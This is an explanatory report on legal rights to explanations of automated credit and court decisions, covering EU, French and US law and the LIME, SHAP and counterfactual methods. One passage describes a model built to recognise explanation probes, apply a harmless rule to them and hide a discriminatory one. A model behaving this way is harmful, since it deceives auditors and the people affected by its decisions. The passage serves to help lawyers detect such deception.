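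Scholars disagree about how much of this the law requires. Deeks reports that Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think an agency will generally succeed if it can show that the algorithm works as intended and serves a justified objective. Danielle Citron worries that courts cannot review a decision properly without seeing the rules that the agency actually applied. Coglianese and Lehr's position is more convincing for a general regulation than for an individual's benefits claim, because a good average record does not show that officials treated a particular claimant correctly. Deeks expects courts to ask about the whole model when they review regulations and about the particular result in individual cases. She adds that judges might defer less to an agency that bought an opaque system, since its prediction rests on a private company's expertise.

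The company's adviser should start before anyone complains. She needs the causal explanation and the legal justification side by side, so that she finds any mismatch before an opponent does. If the bank's logs show a penalty for a short stay and its letter mentions only a fixed-term contract, the letter becomes evidence against the bank. She would also much rather know before the launch if nobody at the bank can defend the address term. Getting the facts may be difficult because several firms may have built and supplied the system, and Górski notes that each may know only its own part. The adviser can therefore write a right to information into the supply contract. To protect trade secrets, Deeks suggests protective orders, in which a court limits what the other side may do with confidential material. Kolarova and Schmude expect the duty to justify decisions to make everyone involved with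 a system think earlier about their social and legal responsibilities.

Individual letters give a regulator poor evidence. The bank could send 1,000 refused applicants a flawless account of their own scores, and none of them could tell from it that the address term had shut out recent immigrants far more often than other people. The regulator needs results broken down by group, records of testing, and access to the system to run its own tests. Source code, which Górski considers useless to customers, can help an authority that employs engineers. He also recalls the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families while officials relied on the computer's results. A single family could discover that it had been treated unfairly, but showing a pattern required information about many families.

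### Why people should be able to contest decisions

The applicant's lawyer wants information mainly to contest the refusal. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask why contestation matters, because the answer affects what an explanation has to contain. They write about AI that assists judges and compare four theories of procedural justice, the branch of legal philosophy that studies what makes a procedure fair.

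In Richard Posner's version of law and economics, legal procedure should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. On this view, a court should explain its software only if the errors people catch as a result would have cost more than the explanations. It might therefore leave small traffic cases unexplained. But software can repeat one mistake in thousands of small cases, so the total harm may be large.

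Ronald Dworkin held that a person with the law on her side is entitled to win, even if society as a whole is worse off. Litigants therefore need specific explanations that are faithful, meaning they match what the system computed. Otherwise they will put their effort into attacking factors that hardly affected the decision. Dworkin did not claim that everyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and he left the amount spent on accuracy to democratic decision.

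In theories based on dignity, participation is valuable for its own sake because a litigant is a rational person who should have a say in how a court applies the law to her. Some writers in this tradition accept a plausible approximation of what the AI system did as an explanation, because litigants also have to make do with a judge's stated reasons.

The relational theory starts from how authorities treat people. Courts should be impartial and trustworthy, show respect, and listen to litigants even when nothing they say can change the outcome. An explanation must above all make sense to the person receiving it. Someone who asks how the benefit rules apply to her will not feel heard if the court tells her how a language model breaks up text.

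The last two theories both allow explanations that are friendly but false. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn of "procedural sedatives", explanations that make people feel fairly treated while the injustice continues. Their own proposal keeps the relational theory's concern for litigants who lack time, money or expertise, and adds a requirement that explanations be specific and faithful. They would accept less accurate software to get this. In return, they expect that litigants who can challenge a system effectively will expose its errors and so improve its decisions. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and it works only if people actually bring challenges.

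### An experiment with 859 adults

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about joint work with Trinity College Dublin, describes an experiment on how explanations affect people's responses to such decisions. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

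The press release is probably about *Explanation matters*, a paper listed in Brian Barry's Trinity College Dublin staff profile, *Professor Brian Barry*. Its title mentions trust and perceptions of procedural justice, which were also the subjects of the experiment. FindAPhD has also advertised a doctoral project on trust in AI court tools under the joint supervision of Barry and Marius Claudy, the researcher quoted in the release.

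Explanations raised cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional (affective) trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute the gain in trust to a stronger sense that the procedure was fair. The most important part of this was feeling respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

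A general account of how the AI works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the account of the recommendation, even though it gives a litigant no information about whether the ruling in her own case is right. People seem to have responded largely to the courtesy of an explanation, as the relational theory would predict. If the scale ran from one to seven, both groups that received explanations still leaned towards appealing, because they remained above the midpoint of 4.

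Other research supports the finding that fair treatment affects how people respond to courts. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people regarded proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human one. A hearing and more understandable decisions narrowed the gap. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* examined real defendants in Dutch criminal cases. Those who felt more fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against their outcomes, though this correlation cannot show which came first.

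The Dublin participants only imagined losing a case, which is much easier than losing one. They faced no debt, eviction or prison sentence, and saying they would appeal had no consequences for them. Evidence from real cases is missing. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through it.

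### Fewer appeals and wrong decisions

An explanation that persuades the losing party not to appeal a correct ruling saves her money and months of worry, and gives the court time for other cases. But if the ruling is wrong, the same explanation leaves her without a remedy. As described in the press release, the Dublin groups differed in the explanation they received, not in whether the imagined ruling was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations discouraged appeals against correct rulings, wrong ones or both.

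An explanation can reduce the number of appeals while leaving more wrong rulings uncorrected. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the losers appeal in both the wrongly and the correctly decided cases. If every justified appeal succeeds and every other appeal fails, the court hears 500 appeals and 50 wrong rulings remain. If the court then adds a reassuring explanation that contains no information about people's own cases, and the share who appeal falls to 40 per cent in both groups, it hears 400 appeals and 60 wrong rulings remain.

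A specific and faithful explanation could instead help some people recognise an error and appeal, and show others that they had no case. If 80 per cent of those with wrong rulings appealed and 30 per cent of the rest did, the court would hear 350 appeals and leave 20 wrong rulings in place. Appeals fall with either explanation, so a court that counts only appeals could judge both a success. To find out which effect its explanations have, the court would need someone independent to recheck a sample of the rulings that nobody appealed.

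## What the law obliges decision-makers to explain

The refused applicant's right to a specific and faithful explanation depends on where she lives and who turned her down. If she lives in the EU, her lawyer will start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

### The GDPR and a disputed right

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards for her. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision.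 Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use her data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help judges interpret the regulation but are not binding. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and lists a right to an explanation of the decision among the safeguards.

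The idea predates the GDPR and goes back to French law of the late 1970s. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already gave people access to the logic of automated decisions. The modern dispute began when Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect let people ask why an algorithm had decided as it did. They thought an adequate answer would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction.

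Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in an article that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision it has already made, and found that the binding text required only the first. Legislators had removed the right to an explanation from the binding text during negotiations and left it in the recital. Articles 13, 14 and 15 all use the same phrase about "the logic involved", but Articles 13 and 14 tell controllers what to disclose around the time they obtain the data, when there is usually no decision to explain. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that the phrase could not mean much more in Article 15. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

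### When a credit score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives the final interpretation of EU law, first had to settle what counts as a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts how people will behave by assigning them to groups of others with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

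Under that last argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic to her, and the lender could not explain it because it had never had the information. The administrative court in Wiesbaden pointed out this gap, and the CJEU agreed. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU ruled that the agency's calculation of the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

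After this ruling, an agency can owe the explanation even though it never deals with the applicant. The position is less clear for a bank that calculates its own scores and passes them to a loan officer. If the officer only explains the refusal afterwards, as some banks in the ECB's workshops described, the decision was still solely automated because the officer took no part in it. The case is harder if the officer reads the file and sometimes overrules the score. The applicant's lawyer can argue that the bank still draws strongly on the score. The bank can reply that the CJEU was closing a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision, whereas here one company does both and has all the information.

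German law has its own rule on scoring, which is especially relevant to an applicant who lost points for a recent move. It bans the use of scores based on address data alone, and if address data play any part, the person must be told before the score is calculated. The data used must also be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. A lawyer could dispute whether years at an address count as address data. More basically, the Wiesbaden court worried that the rule covers only the use of scores and so might not authorise producing them.

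### A refused phone contract

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 that court found that the agency had broken the GDPR.

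CK won that case, but the agency sent her nothing new, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. She sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert concluded that the agency had to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while in the profiling behind the refusal she was rated as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

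The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result. Its main argument was that the explanation's purpose is to let people use their right to contest a decision, which they cannot sensibly do without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. It overturns the main conclusion of Wachter and her co-authors, but their point that the right covers only some automated decisions still stands.

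The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The CJEU added that complicated processing does not release a controller from its duty. Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the controller used them. The press release isn't binding, but the judgment's wording supports this broader requirement, because a list of the data used would not explain the procedure.

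For credit profiling, the CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. The bank could tell the applicant it refused that it would have lent to her if she had lived at her address for two years and owed 10,000 euros instead of 15,000. That would be much more useful to her than the ten numbers in the network.

But the bank could also write that it would have lent to her if she had owed nothing. That would be true, since her score would have been exactly 1, but it would completely hide the role of her address. A lawyer should therefore treat the CJEU's suggestion as one possible way to comply and hold the bank to the main requirement. The address term was one of the principles "actually applied", so a letter that leaves it out doesn't meet that requirement, even if every sentence in it is correct.

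*Data Protection Report*, a law-firm blog, welcomes the ruling as confirmation that companies need not, and should not, disclose the algorithm. The "should not" goes too far. The CJEU said that *merely* handing over a formula is insufficient, so a court can still order a company to disclose it when an expert needs it. The blog has a better argument for restraint in a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which participants who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings were, on average, worse at judging its decisions. That supports sending customers a short letter, but not withholding the details from their experts.

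The ruling is weaker on verification. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow CK to check whether it was true. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data under the general right of access, and that the agency had to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one behind the refusal. It did not adopt the expert's list or say that she must be able to repeat the calculation. If an applicant receives a clear and plausible letter that is false, she may have to rely on a data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs, to discover this.

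*Data Protection Report* considers it unclear whether a bank could comply if it used the network with more than a million weights, and warns that explanations of such models may be costly and approximate. Part of this worry is misplaced, because the bank can rerun even a very large network with changed data and report the result. Describing the principles applied is harder, because somebody has to choose a few out of thousands of interacting influences, and the CJEU did not say how accurate that selection must be. The court also did not say that a bank must stop using a model it cannot explain. But if complexity is no excuse, the bank breaks the law whenever somebody asks for an explanation and it cannot give one.

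### Trade secrets before a judge

Dun & Bradstreet relied on an Austrian provision that normally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would.

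Under this procedure, a company may still be able to keep information secret, since the GDPR also protects companies' rights. But it can no longer judge its own claim to secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ. Such a rule would have helped Eric Loomis, because nobody outside Northpointe had to look at the formula in his case.

The procedure depends on who does the weighing. *Data Protection Report* asks whether courts and authorities have the expertise to understand what they receive and the means to keep it safe, and how a company could appeal before its secret is disclosed. A table of a deep network's million weights reveals little to a judge, though a competitor who copied it would learn a great deal. A judge would do better to let an independent expert run the model on the applicant's data and report back.

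### The new rule for consumer credit

The applicant's best claim against a bank may now come from a more specific law, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225). Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The assessment need not be solely automated, so the article still applies if a bank officer looks at the score. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

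EU countries have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. Because it is a directive, the applicant relies on her country's law implementing it. If her country is late in passing that law, she generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private bank.

The duty falls on the lender, even if an agency supplied the score. SCHUFA's clients did not know how it weighed its factors, and under this rule such a lender would have to find out or change supplier. A lender using a deep network could comply about as well as under the GDPR, but the right to a review requires more of the bank's staff. An officer who can report only that the network produced −0.5 has not reviewed the decision. The officer must understand the score well enough to recognise when the applicant's reply, perhaps that she moved for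 a better job, is a reason to depart from it.

### Article 86 and the digital omnibus

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

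Like the new credit rule, this right covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. Annex III lists credit scoring, along with uses in employment, education and law enforcement. But it leaves out software for detecting financial fraud, which is what the banks in the ECB's study mainly used neural networks for. A customer whose account a bank freezes after a fraud alert could rely only on the GDPR, and only if no human took a real part in the decision.

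EU or national law may restrict the right in Article 86, which applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it. A borrower refused credit in a country that has implemented the Consumer Credit Directive will therefore probably rely on that directive instead. Article 86 matters more to a job applicant or benefit claimant whose case a person decided using a score, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover such a decision.

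Formally, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the AI Act originally set for most of its rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the original date, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms.

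Article 86 may not apply to anything in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A claimant could reply that Annex III explicitly names credit scoring and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to. The bank's position seems stronger, because Article 6 also exempts some systems on the list from the high-risk label, so being listed is not enough to make a system high-risk.

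Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that puts a scoring network into service in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. Courts will probably have to decide whether retraining a network on new data changes its design significantly.

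Two courts have already asked the CJEU about Article 86. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (CJEU, 2025), a Sofia court asks whether a phone customer may learn how an automated system produced her bills and which parameters it used. A second reference, reported by EU Law Radar, asks whether it is enough that an expert has checked the system's result using professional skill and experience. Smith concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither case could succeed on the basis of Article 86 yet. The second question is still worth answering, because if an expert's approval were enough, the affected person would learn that somebody trusts the result but not why the system reached it.

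A deployer using a deep network could meet much of Article 86 without examining how the network works internally. It can describe the system's role (advisory or decisive, one factor or the only one) from its own procedures. It can easily state the "main elements of the decision" if an official weighed several factors, but this is hard if she simply followed the system's score. The deployer may also need help from the company that built the system, but the AI Act's duty on providers to supply usable information about high-risk systems is among the rules postponed to December 2027.

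### France and algorithms that revise their own rules

French law is stricter with public authorities. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, if an authority uses an algorithm to help make a decision about someone, that person can ask how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters it applied to her. Where appropriate, the answer must include the weighting of those parameters. The law also covers software that only assists an official.

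The requirement to disclose weightings suits a points table but not a neural network, because the weight on income in the bank's small network can be 1 or 10 without changing anyone's score. An authority could technically comply by printing the weights, but they would not help the citizen understand the decision.

In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, set the conditions in its decision 2018-765 DC. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and explain its main characteristics on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision on the algorithm alone. A person can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying only on the algorithm. The person can then go to court. Authorities may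 not use sensitive data in decisions made by algorithm alone.

The Council went further on learning systems. An authority must understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated her case. The Council therefore said that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

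Taken literally, this prohibition does not cover most neural networks, because a network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise anything while in use, and the authority can test each new version before release. The real obstacle is the duty to explain in detail, which also affects what "validation" can mean. An authority may say it validated a network by measuring its errors on held-back cases and still not know which rule it approved. If the Council meant that officials must understand the rule, a deep network could hardly ever decide alone, but if good test results are enough, the prohibition excludes very little. The first reading fits better with the Council's reasoning, which derives the prohibition from the duty to explain.

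The CJEU and the Constitutional Council also treat secrecy differently. Under the GDPR, a judge weighs a company's secret against the person's interest in seeing it. In France, a public authority can keep the secret, but it may not then decide by algorithm alone. This gives authorities a reason to ask suppliers for openness before buying a system. But the French rule does not bind private banks, and an authority can avoid the strictest conditions by having an official take part in the decision.

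### Teachers who could not check their scores

In the United States, the strongest challenge to a secret score was based on the constitution. The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has added to pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union argued that this violated teachers' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something that belongs to them, in this case a protected job.

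A federal judge in Texas let that claim go to trial. A teacher facing dismissal must be told the grounds in enough detail to show any error in them. The union's expert examined some of the material under a confidentiality order but could not reproduce the scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because each teacher's score depended on other teachers' results and changing one could change many. The judge considered it a sufficient remedy to stop the district from using the secret scores in this way, and he did not require SAS to reveal its trade secret.

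The union also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for personnel decisions, but the judge rejected this because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. Under the ruling, a teacher is entitled to a chance to find mistakes in the calculation of her score, but not to a good scoring method. The parties settled later in 2017, before a final judgment, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

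A neural network could pass the Houston test more easily than the European one, though EVAAS itself was not a neural network. If the district gave the teacher's expert the weights and her data under a confidentiality order, the expert could run the network and confirm the score exactly, but both might still not understand why it was low. A lawyer who suspects an error will often want both the explanation in words that CK needed and the ability to repeat the calculation that the Houston teachers needed.

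### American notices for refused credit

A borrower refused by an American bank can rely on a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, instead of the constitution. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must tell her of a refusal or other adverse action, normally within 30 days of her completed application. She is entitled to the principal reasons, stated specifically. The lender may not simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Unlike the GDPR, these rules apply equally to human and automated decisions, so the bank cannot avoid them by changing whether a loan officer is involved.

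But the reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence", for example, is enough. The refused applicant in this report's example could receive a lawful notice giving that reason and still not know whether she had lived at her address too briefly or too long. Either was possible in the old points system described by Selbst and Barocas, which favoured both the newest arrivals and people who had stayed for many years.

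The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. This requirement of faithfulness is hard to meet with a deep network. One method the commentary suggests is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. That works for a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. Even the bank's ten-number network has no separate points for income and debt, because the unit h1 combines them before the network computes the score. The lender has to choose how to divide the result between them, and a different method may produce a different list of principal reasons.

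The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders were responsible for the notices even when another company supplied the model. A second circular, CFPB (2023), said lenders could not tick reasons on the agency's sample form if those reasons did not accurately identify why the model had refused someone.

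Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the many documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that nobody can claim to rely on unlawful guidance, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that sends false reasons still breaks the law, and a refused applicant can still sue. But she has lost an official statement that an opaque model is no excuse, which European applicants now have in a binding judgment. Her lawyer has to derive that rule from the regulation, which requires specific reasons from every lender, with no exception for models that are hard to explain.

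## Explanations computed after the decision

A lender that must give its principal reasons for refusing an applicant cannot read them directly from a deep network. It must use a separate method to compute an after-the-fact explanation, meaning one produced once the model has decided. The three best-known methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. An engineer gives the network altered versions of an applicant's data, records the scores, and derives an explanation from how the scores change. This works on any model, even one whose weights a supplier keeps secret, but the explanation depends on which alterations the engineer tries.

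The bank's ten-number network is convenient for trying the methods because anyone can check the results by hand. The refused applicant earns 30,000 euros, owes 15,000 and has lived at her address for one year. Her score is −0.5, and the bank lends at scores of 1 or more.

### LIME: a straight line near one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. It relies on the hope that a complicated model behaves simply over a small range. The engineer invents many people who differ slightly from the applicant, runs them all through the network, and fits a simple formula to their scores:

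g = w0 + w1·a + w2·b + w3·c

As before, a is income, b is debt and c is years at the address. The fitting procedure finds the weights that minimize the average squared difference between g and the network's score, counting people close to the applicant more heavily. These weights are the explanation. If the average squared difference is zero, g matches the network's score exactly for everyone in the neighbourhood.

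Near the applicant both hidden units are positive, so the network's score is (a − b − 1) − (2 − c) = a − b + c − 3. If the invented people are close enough to her, LIME finds exactly this formula, with weights of +1 for each 10,000 euros of income, −1 for each 10,000 euros of debt and +1 for each year at the address.

The engineer chooses the size of the neighbourhood in LIME. Suppose she tries stays of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years and counts them all equally. The weight on the address then drops to 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.14. This suggests that every year is worth half a point, but in the network each of the first two years is worth a whole point and later years are worth nothing. LIME also invents people at random, so the line can change from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning that fitting a LIME explanation involves several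 sources of uncertainty.

An engineer who has the weights doesn't need the sampling for networks like the bank's. The graph of such a network's score is made of flat pieces joined at the edges, and backpropagation can compute the exact slopes of the piece an applicant is on. But in a network with 2,000 hidden units, the pieces may be so small that the slopes no longer apply after an input changes by a few euros.

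Even exact slopes show the applicant only what small changes would do to her score, not why she fell 1.5 points short. She can't use them to rank the reasons either, because their size depends on the units. If the bank counted income in thousands of euros, the weight on income would be 0.1 instead of 1, but the decision would be the same.

### Shapley values: dividing the gap between two people

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP, which builds on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the quantity to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and a reference person's. The engineer starts with the reference person and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, noting how much the score moves at each switch. The effect of a switch can depend on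 what has already changed, so she averages over all possible orders. For input i, the result is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score for a person with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference person's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S are switched before input i, and the second is the effect of switching i.

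Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties. One of them is that the contributions add up exactly to the gap. The reference person is still a free choice, however. The bank would have lent to all four people in this table:

| Reference person | Their score | Income | Debt | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40,000, owes 10,000, 3 years at address | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
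| Earns 30,000, owes nothing, 5 years | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Earns 30,000, owes 10,000, 2 years | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Earns 60,000, owes 40,000, 2 years | 1 | −2 | +1.5 | −1 |

When the applicant is compared with the first person, her income and her short stay count equally against her. Her debt is the main reason in the second comparison, and her address is the main reason in the third. In the last comparison, her income is the main reason and her debt counts in her favour, because she owes less than the reference person.

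The order of the switches matters only in the last row. Lowering the reference person's income first reduces the score by 1, since h1 cannot fall below zero, and lowering the debt then adds 0.5. Lowering the debt first adds 2.5, and lowering the income then subtracts 3. Averaged over the two orders, the effects are −2 for income and +1.5 for debt.

Three inputs give only eight combinations to run, but large models have too many combinations to run them all, so the software usually has to estimate the values. It also commonly averages over a background group, which somebody has to choose, instead of using one reference person.

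### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation states which changes in a person's data would have changed the decision. The idea came into the legal debate from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They hoped counterfactuals would help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Formally, the engineer looks for data x′ that

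minimise distance(x, x′) while decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the applicant's actual data. The bank would have lent to her with an income of 45,000 euros, or with no debt, or with one more year at the address and 5,000 euros less debt. A longer stay alone would never have been enough.

Which of these is closest depends on how the engineer measures distance. If 10,000 euros count as much as one year and she adds up the changes, all three are 1.5 away. If she uses straight-line distance, the closest answer changes everything a little, to an income of 35,000 euros, debts of 10,000 and a stay of a year and a half. The applicant would measure distance differently. Waiting a year while paying off 5,000 euros is probably much easier for her than getting a 50 per cent raise.

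The formula also treats the inputs as if people could change them separately. If the applicant reaches 45,000 euros by taking a job in another city, her time at the address falls to zero, her score is 0, and the bank refuses her again.

A counterfactual does have one advantage over the other two methods. Somebody with access to the network can check it by running it once.

### Choosing the answer that suits the bank

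On the toy network, the three methods give different results for income, though none is wrong. LIME gives income a weight of 1. Its Shapley value is 0 when the applicant is compared with one reference person and −2 when she is compared with another. A counterfactual shows that she would have got the loan with a higher income. Each method describes a different aspect of the same computation, so a lawyer who asks only for "the explanation" lets the bank choose which one to provide.

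The number of ways to explain a decision keeps growing. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77 per cent proposed new methods.

A dishonest company can also build a model that fools LIME and SHAP, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. Both methods test the model on invented people, many of whom do not look like real cases, and a program can learn to spot these. The researchers' model applied a discriminatory rule to cases that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest, so the explanations described the harmless rule. The bank could hide its address term the same way, and LIME would give it a weight near zero. To catch this, an expert could compare the bank's decisions on real applicants who have similar finances but have lived at their addresses for different lengths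 of time.

The bank does not need such tricks, though. If it fears a claim that the address term discriminates against recent immigrants, it can compute honest Shapley values with the person who earns 30,000 and owes nothing as the reference, and report debt as the main reason. The applicant's lawyer should therefore ask for the method, the reference person and the other settings, and whether the bank fixed them before it saw the applicant's case. The lawyer can also have an expert repeat the calculation with other reference people. In all four rows of the table, the address lowers the applicant's score by a full point, so that finding doesn't depend on which reference person the bank chose.

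### Tests of faithfulness that contradict each other

Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately what it scored. If a bank's explanations are challenged, it is not enough for the bank to say that it tested them and found them faithful, because tests of faithfulness can disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared three published tests and proved that any two of them rank some explanations in opposite orders.

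One test of faithfulness, *comprehensiveness*, removes the factors that an explanation names and measures how far the model's score falls. The explanation counts as faithful if the fall is large. Another test, *sufficiency*, keeps only the named factors, and the explanation counts as faithful if the score falls only slightly.

The tests can conflict, as they do for an applicant whom Shanklin and colleagues invented for another purpose. Her score measures the risk of default, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit together add 4 points, but either one alone would add nothing. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit checks by other lenders add 2.5. Her score is therefore 9.5 points above the reference person's.

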